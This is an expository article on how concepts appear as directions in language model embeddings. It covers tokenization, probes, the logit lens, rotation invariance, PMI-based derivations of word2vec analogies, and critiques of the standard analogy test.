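# Concepts as Directions in Language Model Embeddings, and Their Relation to Tokens

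## Tokens, vectors, neurons and directions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The network can only do arithmetic, so it first converts each piece of text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A list of two numbers can represent a point on a sheet of paper, or the arrow from the centre to that point. Similarly, a list of 768 numbers can represent a point or an arrow in a 768-dimensional space. In trained models, words with related meanings tend to have nearby vectors.

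The differences between word vectors also seem to matter. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) credits Mikolov and colleagues with the early evidence, from 2013. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". If that holds generally, a concept corresponds to a direction, which normally involves many of a vector's numbers. Alternatively, each concept could have its own unit, a single number that rises when the concept is present and otherwise stays near zero. We need some terms to decide between these views and to find out how far a concept's direction depends on the way a word is written.

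### One word on its way through a model

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trains models of the same class as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In these models, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. If the text ends in "apple" and the vocabulary has an entry for it, the model looks that entry up in a table with one row of 768 numbers per token. The row is the token's input embedding. Training sets the numbers, and afterwards the row is the same in every sentence, whether "apple" means the fruit or is part of a company's name.

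Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state for "apple" is still 768 numbers long, but it can now reflect all the text before it.

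At the end, the model compares the last hidden state with the output embeddings, which again have one vector per token. (Oskin's models use a single table for input and output; other models learn two.) It takes the inner product of the hidden state with each output embedding, multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. This gives 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The vector at this position therefore starts out as a vector for "apple" and ends up as a prediction of what comes after "apple", so the final hidden state is not simply a better vector for the word.

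### Words and tokens

Several tokens can stand for the word "apple", although the example assumed only one. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts 11 entries for the word in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4, among them "apple", "Apple" and "APPLE". Each entry has its own row in the embedding table, and nothing in the architecture links the rows, so the model had to learn any similarity between them from text.

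Other words have no row of their own. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the split changes with capitals, leading spaces and neighbouring punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list variants of this word that use 22 distinct tokens in total. The problem is worse in inflected languages. The forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high) use 19 tokens, not counting capitalized forms or compound words. No input embedding can hold the meaning of "strawberry", since pieces such as "aw" also appear in other words. If the model has a single vector for the word, its early layers must have built it from the pieces, a process researchers call detokenization. A reference to "the vector for strawberry" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the spelling and the layer.

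### The measuring tools

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

People often use "neuron" for any number inside a network, but Ferrando and colleagues use it more narrowly. A feed-forward block multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get a longer list (3,072 numbers in Oskin's models), applies a curved function to each number separately, and multiplies the results by another matrix to get back to 768. The neurons are the 3,072 values just after the curved function, so twelve layers have 36,864 neurons. The coordinates of an embedding or a hidden state are not neurons in this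 sense.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects hidden states from positive and negative sentences, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the classifier is linear, its weights form a vector that is a candidate direction for the concept. A probe may learn the task on its own instead of finding information the model had already computed, so careful studies also train one on randomised labels. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a probe also needs labels, so it can only find distinctions that somebody has thought to name.

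Patching and ablation change the model's internals. In patching, the researcher copies a vector from one run of the model into another and observes the effect on the output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying a feed-forward output from one prompt's run into another's changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zeros or an average value. Zeros are cruder because they can put the model in a state that no real text produces.

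The logit lens multiplies a hidden state from the middle of the network directly by the output embeddings, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks the tokens by the scores they get from that hidden state. The method takes little compute and no training, but it is largely uninformative in most layers. In Oskin's 12-layer models, the final prediction becomes the lens's top token for good at layer 9.2 on average, and at 39% of positions this happens only at the last layer. Oskin finds that most of the earlier layers' computation happens in directions nearly at right angles to those the output embeddings pick up. So an unintelligible reading at layer 4 is no evidence that the model lacks the concept there. A "tuned lens", which first passes the hidden state through a learned translation for its layer, recovers more.

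### Three claims that often run together

"Language models represent meaning geometrically" can mean at least three things.

The clustering claim is that tokens with related meanings have embeddings with high cosine similarity. For example, "king" lies near "queen", and both lie far from "carburettor". The claim is only about which tokens are close together, so it would hold for any arrangement of tokens within a cluster.

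The contrast claim is about how word vectors are arranged relative to each other. An attribute with two values, such as male and female, has a contrast direction if the difference between the two words' vectors is roughly the same across pairs. For example, "woman" minus "man" would roughly equal "queen" minus "king" and "aunt" minus "uncle". Adding this difference to the vector of a male word then gives approximately the vector of its female counterpart. The two vectors in a pair need not be close together.

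The presence claim is about concepts that have no counterpart. No word relates to "black hole" as "queen" relates to "king", so there is no pair of vectors to subtract. There could still be a presence direction, along which a vector extends further when the text is about black holes, and the inner product with that direction would measure how far. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction using the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept that researchers found and manipulated inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The survey notes that the best-known formal account of linear representations, which builds on pairs of opposed words, does not naturally extend to such concepts. "Black hole" is also two words. If the vocabulary has no single entry for the phrase, researchers have to look for its presence direction in the hidden states.

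Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Words can form neat clusters even if there is no gender direction, and finding a perfect gender direction would not show whether "black hole" has a direction.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's vectors had only two dimensions, whose coordinates happened to represent "royal" and "female", and we rotated all the vectors by 45 degrees about the origin.

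| Word | Original (royal, female) | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| woman | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| king | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| queen | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Before the rotation, woman minus man and queen minus king are both (0, 1). Afterwards, both are (−0.71, 0.71), so the contrast direction has moved, but the two pairs still share it. The cosine similarity of "king" and "queen" is 0.71 before and after. Royalty still has a presence direction, which is now (0.71, 0.71). The inner product with it is still 1 for "king" and "queen" and 0 for "man" and "woman".

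After the rotation, the individual coordinates no longer stand for royalty or gender. The first is now 0.71 times (royal minus female), and the second is 0.71 times (royal plus female). The model still represents both concepts, but in directions that run diagonally to the coordinate axes. Someone who studied only the first coordinate might miss them, because it is positive for "king", negative for "woman" and zero for both "man" and "queen".

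### Where single coordinates have a standing

Whether it is sensible to look at single coordinates depends on whether anything in the model would notice such a rotation.

For word2vec, the method from 2013 behind much of the early work, nothing would. In its common form word2vec learns two vectors per word, u for the word itself and v for the word as context to others. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, write out what training maximises:

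Σ log σ(u_w · v_c) over word–context pairs seen in the text, plus Σ log σ(−u_w · v_c) over randomly drawn pairs

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The first sum rewards a large inner product for words that occur together, and the second rewards a small one for pairs put together by chance. The vectors enter only through inner products. Rotate all of them by the same amount and every inner product stays as it was, so every term does too. Infinitely many sets of vectors are equally good, and which of them training arrives at depends on the random starting values, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) notes for a closely related version. If royalty ended up on coordinate 1, that would be luck. The point reaches beyond word2vec's variants to GloVe, another well-known method, which also scores a word and its context by an inner product, according to *When Can We Work in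 Embedding Space?* (2026).

Mu and colleagues show that the freedom is wider. Stretching or shearing the word vectors with any invertible matrix leaves the objective unchanged, provided the compensating matrix is applied to the context vectors. In their toy example, two word vectors start at right angles, and the matrix they plot shrinks the angle to about 7 degrees. The objective alone therefore does not fix cosine similarities, which is a problem for the clustering claim. An exact contrast direction survives, because differences that were equal remain equal after the matrix is applied. A small penalty on the length of the vectors leaves only rotations and reflections, which do not change cosine similarities.

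Much the same holds for the hidden states of a transformer. *ARO* (2026) describes this for models that use RMSNorm, a step that rescales a vector by its overall size. If one rotation is applied consistently to the embeddings, the matrices of every layer and the output embeddings, the model still computes the same function. This is a property of the architecture, and training may still favour some coordinates.

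Neurons are different because of the curved function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It leaves "woman" unchanged in the original coordinates, (0, 1), but turns the rotated version, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71). Rotating that back by 45 degrees gives (0.5, 0.5), so "woman" now has a royalty value of 0.5. Rotating before the function and undoing the rotation afterwards therefore changes the network, which means the coordinates at this point are part of how the model works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. One reason they might not is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it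 has dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions.

### What a testable claim has to specify

The claim "gender is a direction" is too vague to disprove. If an experiment fails to find the direction, a defender can say that it used the wrong model or the wrong kind of gender. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should specify the model, the location in it (usually a layer), the concept and the data. The concept then counts as linearly represented if some linear function of the vectors at that location predicts its value with an average error on that data below a tolerance stated in advance.

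Each of the four can change the answer. With the same kind of vectors but different test data, GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the items on one analogy test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The best example of the choice of concept changing the answer is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello, whose hidden states Nanda and colleagues probed. Linear probes that tried to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear code. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, so the model did encode the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour. The layer also matters. One study of six behavioural concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, found that probing worked best at layer 15 of 28. Finally, tests that share a label can measure different concepts.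 For example, turning "king" into "queen" and examining a model's assumptions about an unnamed nurse are both tests of gender, but they test different things.

Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that the literature tends to merge: that a concept can be read from a vector, and that the model uses that information to produce its output. A good probe is enough to show the first claim but not the second, because hidden states hold a great deal of information about the text that produced them, and a probe can pick up some that no later layer uses. To show use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by shifting the hidden state along the supposed direction, and check that the output changes as the concept predicts. A failed intervention doesn't rule out use, because later components can compensate for an ablated one. Ferrando and colleagues describe cases of this self-repair, in which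 a component can matter in normal operation even though removing it changes very little.

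## Mathematical accounts of why word vectors have directions for meaning

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near which others in a long text, so any direction for gender or royalty in its vectors must come from patterns in these co-occurrences. Several groups of researchers have worked out how this could happen, first for word2vec and later for models that predict the next token. They make different assumptions about language and training, and disagree mostly about which of these are realistic.

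### How skip-gram with negative sampling works

The usual form of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. It pairs each word in the text with every other word in a window around it. With a window of two words on either side, the phrase "the old king ruled wisely" yields four pairs for "king": (king, the), (king, old), (king, ruled) and (king, wisely). For each real pair, the method makes k false pairs by keeping "king" and drawing the second word at random from the whole text, so common words come up more often.

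We write w for a word's own vector, which the method uses when the word is at the centre of a window, and c for its context vector. The inner product w · c, put through the function σ from the previous section, is the model's estimate of the probability that the pair is real. For one real pair and its k false ones, training maximises

log σ(w · c) + k · E[log σ(−w · c′)]

where c′ is the vector of a randomly drawn neighbour and E is the average over draws. Added up over the text, this is the two-part objective that Mu and colleagues analysed. After training, most users keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

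### What the inner products settle on

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products would make this objective as large as possible. Their answer uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure that linguists had long used for the association between two words:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all pairs that consist of w and c, and p(w) p(c) is what that share would be if words were paired at random. PMI is zero for a pair that occurs as often as it would at random, positive for a pair that occurs more often and negative for one that occurs less often.

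Suppose the vectors have so many dimensions that each inner product can take any value without affecting the others. Then each pair of words is a separate problem. If the text has N pairs in total, w and c occur together n(w, c) times as a real pair, and on average k · n(w) n(c) / N times as a false one. Writing x for w · c, their part of the objective is

n(w, c) log σ(x) + k · [n(w) n(c) / N] · log σ(−x)

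Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = n(w, c) N / (k · n(w) n(c)), and taking logs gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For example, a text might have a million pairs, with "king" as the centre word in 1,000 and "crown" as the neighbour in 500. Random pairing would put the two together 0.5 times on average, but the text has 20 such pairs, so their PMI is log 40, or 3.69. With k = 5, the sampling adds an average of 2.5 false pairs of "king" and "crown". So 20 out of every 22.5 are real, and the best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 0.89. σ gives 0.89 when the inner product is 2.08, which is the PMI of 3.69 minus log 5.

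In other words, word2vec approximates a very large table that has a row for each word, a column for each context word, and PMI minus log k in each cell. The approximation is the product of two much narrower tables, the word vectors and the context vectors. Levy and Goldberg's table for Wikipedia had 189,533 rows and as many columns, but their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers.

Vectors with so few numbers can't fit the formula exactly. With k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec missed the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000. Most word pairs also never occur, so their PMI is minus infinity, which the vectors can't match. Word2vec handles this partly by giving more weight to errors on frequent pairs than on rare ones, and as a result real vectors fit the formula unevenly.

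### Why words with similar contexts end up together

If we take the formula for two words a and b and subtract, the terms that depend only on the context cancel:

(a − b) · c = PMI(a, c) − PMI(b, c) = log [ p(c | a) / p(c | b) ]

If a and b have the same neighbours equally often, the ratio is 1 for every context word c, so a − b is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, a − b must be zero, so a and b are the same vector. By the same reasoning, words with nearly the same neighbours have nearly the same vector, but how close the vectors are depends on how the context vectors are spread out, and Mu and colleagues' stretching argument applies here. Levy and Goldberg remarked that they knew of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words a large inner product.

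Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, derive a formula for the distance between two words, at the price of more assumptions. They assume that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, that each word's context vector is its word vector times a fixed number λ, and that every word has the same chance of turning up in its own context. Then

λ ‖a − b‖² = α − [ PMI(a, b) + log p(a, b) ]

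where α is a constant. They call the quantity in brackets the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI. The more often two words occur with each other, the closer together they are. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was 0.50, so real vectors follow the formula only loosely.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about spelling variants. "Colour" and "color" have much the same neighbours, which should put their vectors close together. But most writers stick to one spelling, so the two words seldom occur near each other, and the csPMI formula would put their vectors far apart. The formula's assumptions can't all hold for such a pair. Word2vec treats each spelling as an unanalysed symbol, so spelling affects a word's vector only through differences in the texts that use each spelling.

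### What a contrast direction requires

The same subtraction gives a condition for contrast directions. Suppose that for every context word c

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

If "beard" is five times as common near "king" as near "queen", it should also be five times as common near "man" as near "woman". If the ratios match in this way for every context word, then their logs match too, and king − queen and man − woman have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two differences are equal, so the pairs share a contrast direction. Conversely, equal differences imply equal ratios. Pennington and colleagues, who developed GloVe, suggested the ratio condition as an intuition in 2014, and Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved it for vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly.

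This turns a question about vectors into one about language, namely why the ratios in ordinary text should be so regular.

### The binary-attribute model

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, suggest that each word is a bundle of attributes, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. In their model a word is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, for attributes such as royal or not royal. How much more often than chance two words occur together is a product with one factor per attribute:

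M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = factor for attribute 1 × factor for attribute 2 × … × factor for attribute d

The PMI of the two words is the logarithm of M. When both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. (An extra parameter, q, handles attributes where one value is rarer.)

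Take two attributes, royalty with a strength of 0.8 and gender with a strength of 0.5, and four equally common words.

| Word | Royal, female | Ratio with "king" | Log of the ratio | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1, −1 | 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 | 0.99 | (1.05, −0.74) |
| queen | +1, +1 | 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 | −0.11 | (1.05, 0.74) |
| man | −1, −1 | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 | −1.20 | (−1.05, −0.74) |
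| woman | −1, +1 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | −2.30 | (−1.05, 0.74) |

The vectors in the last column come from taking logs, which turns the product into a sum. An attribute of strength s adds δ + γ to the log when two words agree on it and δ − γ when they differ, where

γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)] and δ = ½ log [(1 + s)(1 − s)]

The two δ terms add up to −0.65 for every pair of words, so we can drop them. This leaves 1.10 for royalty and 0.55 for gender, each with a plus sign if the words agree and a minus sign if they don't. The sum of these two terms is the inner product of two vectors, one for each word, whose coordinates are plus or minus the square roots of 1.10 and 0.55, or about 1.05 and 0.74. For "king" and "woman" the inner product is −1.65, and adding back −0.65 gives the −2.30 in the table.

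King minus man plus woman is then (1.05, 0.74), the vector for "queen". This analogy works for any number of attributes of any strength. Royalty also has a presence direction, since all royal words have a positive first coordinate. Korchinski and colleagues' general solution allows any set of perpendicular axes, so a concept need not correspond to a single coordinate, as is also true of word2vec's objective.

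The authors built the model to explain four observations about analogies. They build vectors from the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table, here the table of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for. A vector with K numbers per word keeps the K patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In the example there are four patterns, as M can also be written as

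M = 1 + 0.8 (royal × royal′) + 0.5 (female × female′) + 0.4 (royal × female × royal′ × female′)

where the primes mark the second word's values.

1. *Analogies already appear with only the top few eigenvectors.* After the constant, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues are the attributes themselves. The pattern that combines royalty and gender has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than either.
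2. *Analogies get better as the vectors get longer, and then level off.* Each attribute needs a dimension. Once they all have one, further dimensions have no attributes left to add.
3. *Analogies work better with the logarithm of M than with M itself.* If the vectors come from M and keep all four patterns, the combined pattern spoils the analogy. Its value is −1 for "king" and "woman" and +1 for "queen" and "man", so king minus man plus woman comes to −3 where "queen" has +1. The result then lies closer to "king" than to "queen". Taking logs removes the combined patterns altogether.
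4. *Analogies survive when researchers delete the very pairs that illustrate them.* Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the gender analogy still works after removing all text in which "king" occurs with "queen", "man" with "woman", and so on. In the model, the gender direction comes from how each of these words occurs with the whole vocabulary. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells, and the deletion affects only 256 cells.

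Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on a table of Wikipedia co-occurrences for 10,000 words, and analogies lost little accuracy. No language has a word for every combination of attributes, so they also tested a version with 12 attributes in which they kept a random 15% of the words and added noise. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

The model guarantees the ratio condition because it multiplies independent factors, so it doesn't prove that English has regular ratios. It replaces a condition on thousands of ratios with a more plausible assumption about what words are, and the match with Wikipedia is the evidence for that assumption. The paper lists ambiguous words such as "bank" and attributes that form hierarchies as cases the model leaves out.

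### What the rival derivations assume

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, gave an earlier account that has no attributes. They imagine that a "discourse vector", which represents what the text is about, drifts slowly through space as the text goes on. At each step, a word with vector v appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v), where c is the current discourse vector. Because c moves slowly, neighbouring words come from almost the same c, and words whose vectors point the same way tend to appear together. Averaging over all positions of c gives

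log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Subtracting the first formula for each word from the second leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. Levy and Goldberg needed enough dimensions for a perfect fit, but this result holds for vectors with a few hundred.

To get this result, Arora and colleagues have to assume that word vectors are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions. They report that their own vectors roughly are. Mimno and Thompson found in 2017 that word2vec's vectors are not, and Korchinski and colleagues add that an even spread would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues, whereas the real table's eigenvalues vary widely. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that the approximation error can be as large as the PMI itself, and that it appears larger than the gap between the right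 answer to an analogy and the best wrong one. They argue that an even spread in few dimensions mitigates much of this error, so this part of the argument also depends on isotropy.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, build on the idea of paraphrase. In an earlier version by Gittens and colleagues, a group of words paraphrases a single word if both are likely to have the same neighbours. For example, "royal" and "man" together might paraphrase "king". That version gave simple vector addition only if all words were equally common, which is far from true. Allen and Hospedales work with vectors that factorise the PMI table. They treat "man is to king as woman is to queen" as the same transformation applied to two words, and prove that the linear relation follows, with explicit terms for the error. Their account therefore suits approximate analogies better than an exact theorem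 would. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that it came with no systematic evidence that real words behave this way.

Their own theorem needs neither isotropy nor equally common words. Under the assumptions behind their distance formula, a set of word pairs shares one contrast direction exactly when the following hold:

- Every pair in the set has the same csPMI.
- For any two pairs, the csPMI of the two first words equals that of the two second words.
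- The table rows of any two pairs lie in one plane.

The four-word example passes because "king" and "queen" have the same ratio as "man" and "woman" (0.9), and "king" and "man" have the same ratio as "queen" and "woman" (0.3).

The theorem is exact only under its assumptions. Ethayarajh and colleagues spell out several of these in a later revision, and real text meets them only in part. For instance, the theorem requires how often a word occurs near itself to be strictly proportional to how common the word is, but the correlation between the two was 0.825. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the result of an analogy only has to be closer to the right word than to any other, and because the fit is better for frequent pairs. Countries and their currencies, which occurred together a median of 19 times in their Wikipedia text, do badly in analogies, while common countries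 and their capitals, at about 3,400 times, do well.

The derivations all use PMI, and for exact vectors they must agree with the ratio condition, since it is equivalent to a shared contrast direction. They differ in how they explain why text should satisfy this condition and in how much error they allow in the vectors. The attribute model's explanation seems the most convincing, mainly because the Wikipedia data support several of its predictions about eigenvectors.

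### The order in which word2vec learns its directions

None of this settles which vectors training actually produces. A few hundred dimensions can hold only a simplified version of the PMI table, and there are many ways to simplify it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found an answer by changing the problem slightly. They replace word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate while the inner products are small, use one vector per word instead of two, and choose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then amounts to a least-squares fit to a different table:

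M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

For pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts, M* is almost the same as PMI. For "king" and "queen" in the example, both are −0.105. For rare pairs, M* levels off. It is −1.64 for "king" and "woman", where the PMI is −2.30, and −2 for a pair that never occurs, where the PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to the PMI table is determined mostly by such rare pairs. That may be why vectors from this fit solved only 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec and 66.3% for vectors made directly from M*.

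With this simplification the whole course of training has a formula. The vectors start out tiny and random. They then grow along the eigenvectors of M*, one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The spread of the vectors along direction k follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value s² up to the eigenvalue λ, and takes a time of about

τ = (1/λ) · log(λ / s²)

If one eigenvalue is half as large as another, the model takes almost twice as long to learn its direction. Vectors with more dimensions therefore contain the same directions as those with fewer, plus some that the model learns later.

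In vectors trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first three directions correspond to biography (the nearest words are names such as "jones" and "scott"), government and geography. The eleventh corresponds to warfare. By the hundredth, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme. The earliest directions therefore correspond to topics, and resemble presence directions more than contrasts between paired words.

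Karkada and colleagues examined the difference vectors between pairs of verb forms such as "went" and "going". Each difference was mainly a combination of a handful of the early directions, many of them related to history or change over time, plus what looks like random noise. Adding dimensions at first captures more of what the differences share, but later it adds mostly noise, and the differences agree less well with one another. This is messier than the attribute model, where each attribute has its own eigenvector. If real text behaves like this, an attribute such as tense doesn't have a single axis, even among word2vec's own natural axes.

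The evidence that these results carry over to ordinary word2vec is experimental. The simplified model's directions closely match word2vec's, although word2vec's directions mix somewhat during training. The paper describes one step, for random starting vectors, as a derivation that should be possible to make rigorous but has not yet been proved.

### From word2vec to next-token predictors

The last step of a language model has much the same form as word2vec, since it also scores by inner products. If f(x) is the final hidden state after the context x, and g(y) is the output embedding of token y, the probability that y comes next is

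p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use this to ask why concepts should have directions in such models. They assume that a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts lies behind the text. A context fixes some of these and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

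They derive contrast directions in two ways. One concerns contexts that leave gender open, and it works like the ratio argument for word2vec. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = log [ p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ]

Suppose the right-hand side has the same value in all of these contexts, both for "queen" and "king" and for "woman" and "man". Then the differences queen − king and woman − man have the same inner product with every such f(x), so they are the same vector within the space that these contexts span. The condition holds if gender is statistically independent of all other concepts. Jiang and colleagues accept that this independence assumption is too strict for real language.

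Their other argument is about training on contexts that do determine gender. If a context rules out male words, the probability of "king" should be zero, but softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)). The difference vector g(queen) − g(king) keeps growing, and by a known result about gradient descent, its direction converges to the one that separates "female" contexts from "male" contexts by the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" is trained on the same contexts and converges to the same direction, so the cosine similarity of the two differences approaches 1, even if gender is not independent of the other concepts.

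The proof covers a reduced version of the task, with one concept and two contexts that determine only that concept. The context vectors are held fixed. In a further theorem, the context vectors also change, starting at right angles to the differences they have to match, and the difference between them then lines up with the same direction. In simulations of the full task with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine similarities were all at least 0.97.

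Jiang and colleagues also tested Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2. They took the same sentences in French and Spanish, averaged the difference between the final hidden states, and compared it with the differences between output embeddings for 27 concepts. The match was best for related concepts, but far weaker than in the simulations. They regard this as strong support. It is weaker support for their account of training in particular, because any model that continues French text in French must give French tokens higher scores after French sentences, and that alone guarantees a positive inner product between the two differences.

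*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the matrix-factorisation approach to next-token models, where concepts emerge as the principal components of training-data statistics. The exact formulas hold for a squared-error loss, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy, and under one choice of weights all the components appear at the same time. The one-by-one sequence that Karkada and colleagues describe may therefore be specific to word2vec-like training.

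### What applies only to the final layer

Every step in Jiang and colleagues' proofs uses the inner product of f(x) and g(y), which a language model computes only at its output. The proofs cover differences between output embeddings and differences between final hidden states.

The proofs do not cover input embeddings. If a model uses one table for input and output, as Oskin's models do, a contrast direction among the output embeddings also exists among the input embeddings. When the tables are separate, the proofs do not establish any connection between them.

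The proofs also do not cover hidden states in earlier layers, which attention and feed-forward blocks still have to process before any scoring. A concept could have a curved or scattered representation at layer 4 and a straight direction at the end if the layers in between convert one into the other. Jiang and colleagues leave these layers out and treat f as a table with a freely adjustable vector for every context. This lets them conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture, but it also means that the proofs give no reason to expect straight directions in the middle of the network, so claims about directions there need separate evidence.

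The theory also simplifies by assuming that each combination of concepts corresponds to one token, and that the token determines the concepts. The tokens "apple" and "Apple" would therefore have to differ in some concept, perhaps capitalisation, which would have a contrast direction like any other. A word split into several tokens, such as "strawberry", does not fit this assumption because it has no single output embedding. Jiang and colleagues note that the one-to-one match between tokens and combinations of concepts may not hold in real models.

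## Analogy tests, clusters and human ratings in word2vec-style vectors

If English superlatives share a contrast direction, the step from "big" to "biggest" should also lead from "small" to "smallest". The standard test for this comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), which introduced skip-gram. Later work showed that vectors can pass this test without having a contrast direction, and that vectors with one can still fail a stricter version.

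### The analogy test

Each question uses two pairs of words with the same relation and leaves out the last word, as in "big is to biggest as small is to what?" The predicted answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to biggest − big + small. Only "smallest" counts as correct, so even a synonym would be an error.

Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into 19,544 questions of 14 types. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities and their states. Five types are semantic: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, cities and their states, and male–female pairs such as "brother" and "sister". The other nine are mostly grammatical, such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives. All the words are single tokens, so "New York" doesn't appear.

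Skip-gram vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on 783 million words of news, answered 53.3% of the questions correctly. CBOW, a related method that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, scored 36.1%. It was nearly as good as skip-gram on grammar but got only 15.5% of the semantic questions right, against skip-gram's 50.0%. With 1,000 numbers per word and six billion words of text, skip-gram reached 65.6%. Eight sets of vectors from earlier neural networks scored between 1.8% and 24.6%.

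A random guess from a vocabulary of this size is almost never right, so the vectors contain information relevant to the questions. But a single pair of words gives only a noisy estimate of a relation. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the differences from ten example pairs instead of using one, the accuracy of their best models rose by about 10 percentage points.

### The ban on repeating a question word

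The method also discards the three words in the question before looking for the nearest word, a step the 2013 paper mentions only in brackets. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the test without this step. The nearest word was then the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%, so at most 2% of the answers can have been right. For a question such as scream + debugging − debug, the nearest word is usually "scream". If the method needs this rule to succeed, its success is weaker evidence of how the vectors are arranged, although Linzen grants that a sensible person would also avoid repeating a word from the question.

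With the ban in place, clustering alone can produce correct answers. If "bananas" is the nearest neighbour of "banana", almost any small step away from "banana" will give "bananas" once "banana" itself is out of the running. Linzen measured this effect with simpler methods that don't use the full difference:

- Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word, and ignoring the example pair altogether, solved 70% of the plural questions.
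- Subtracting the difference instead of adding it, which goes in the wrong direction, still solved 45% of them.
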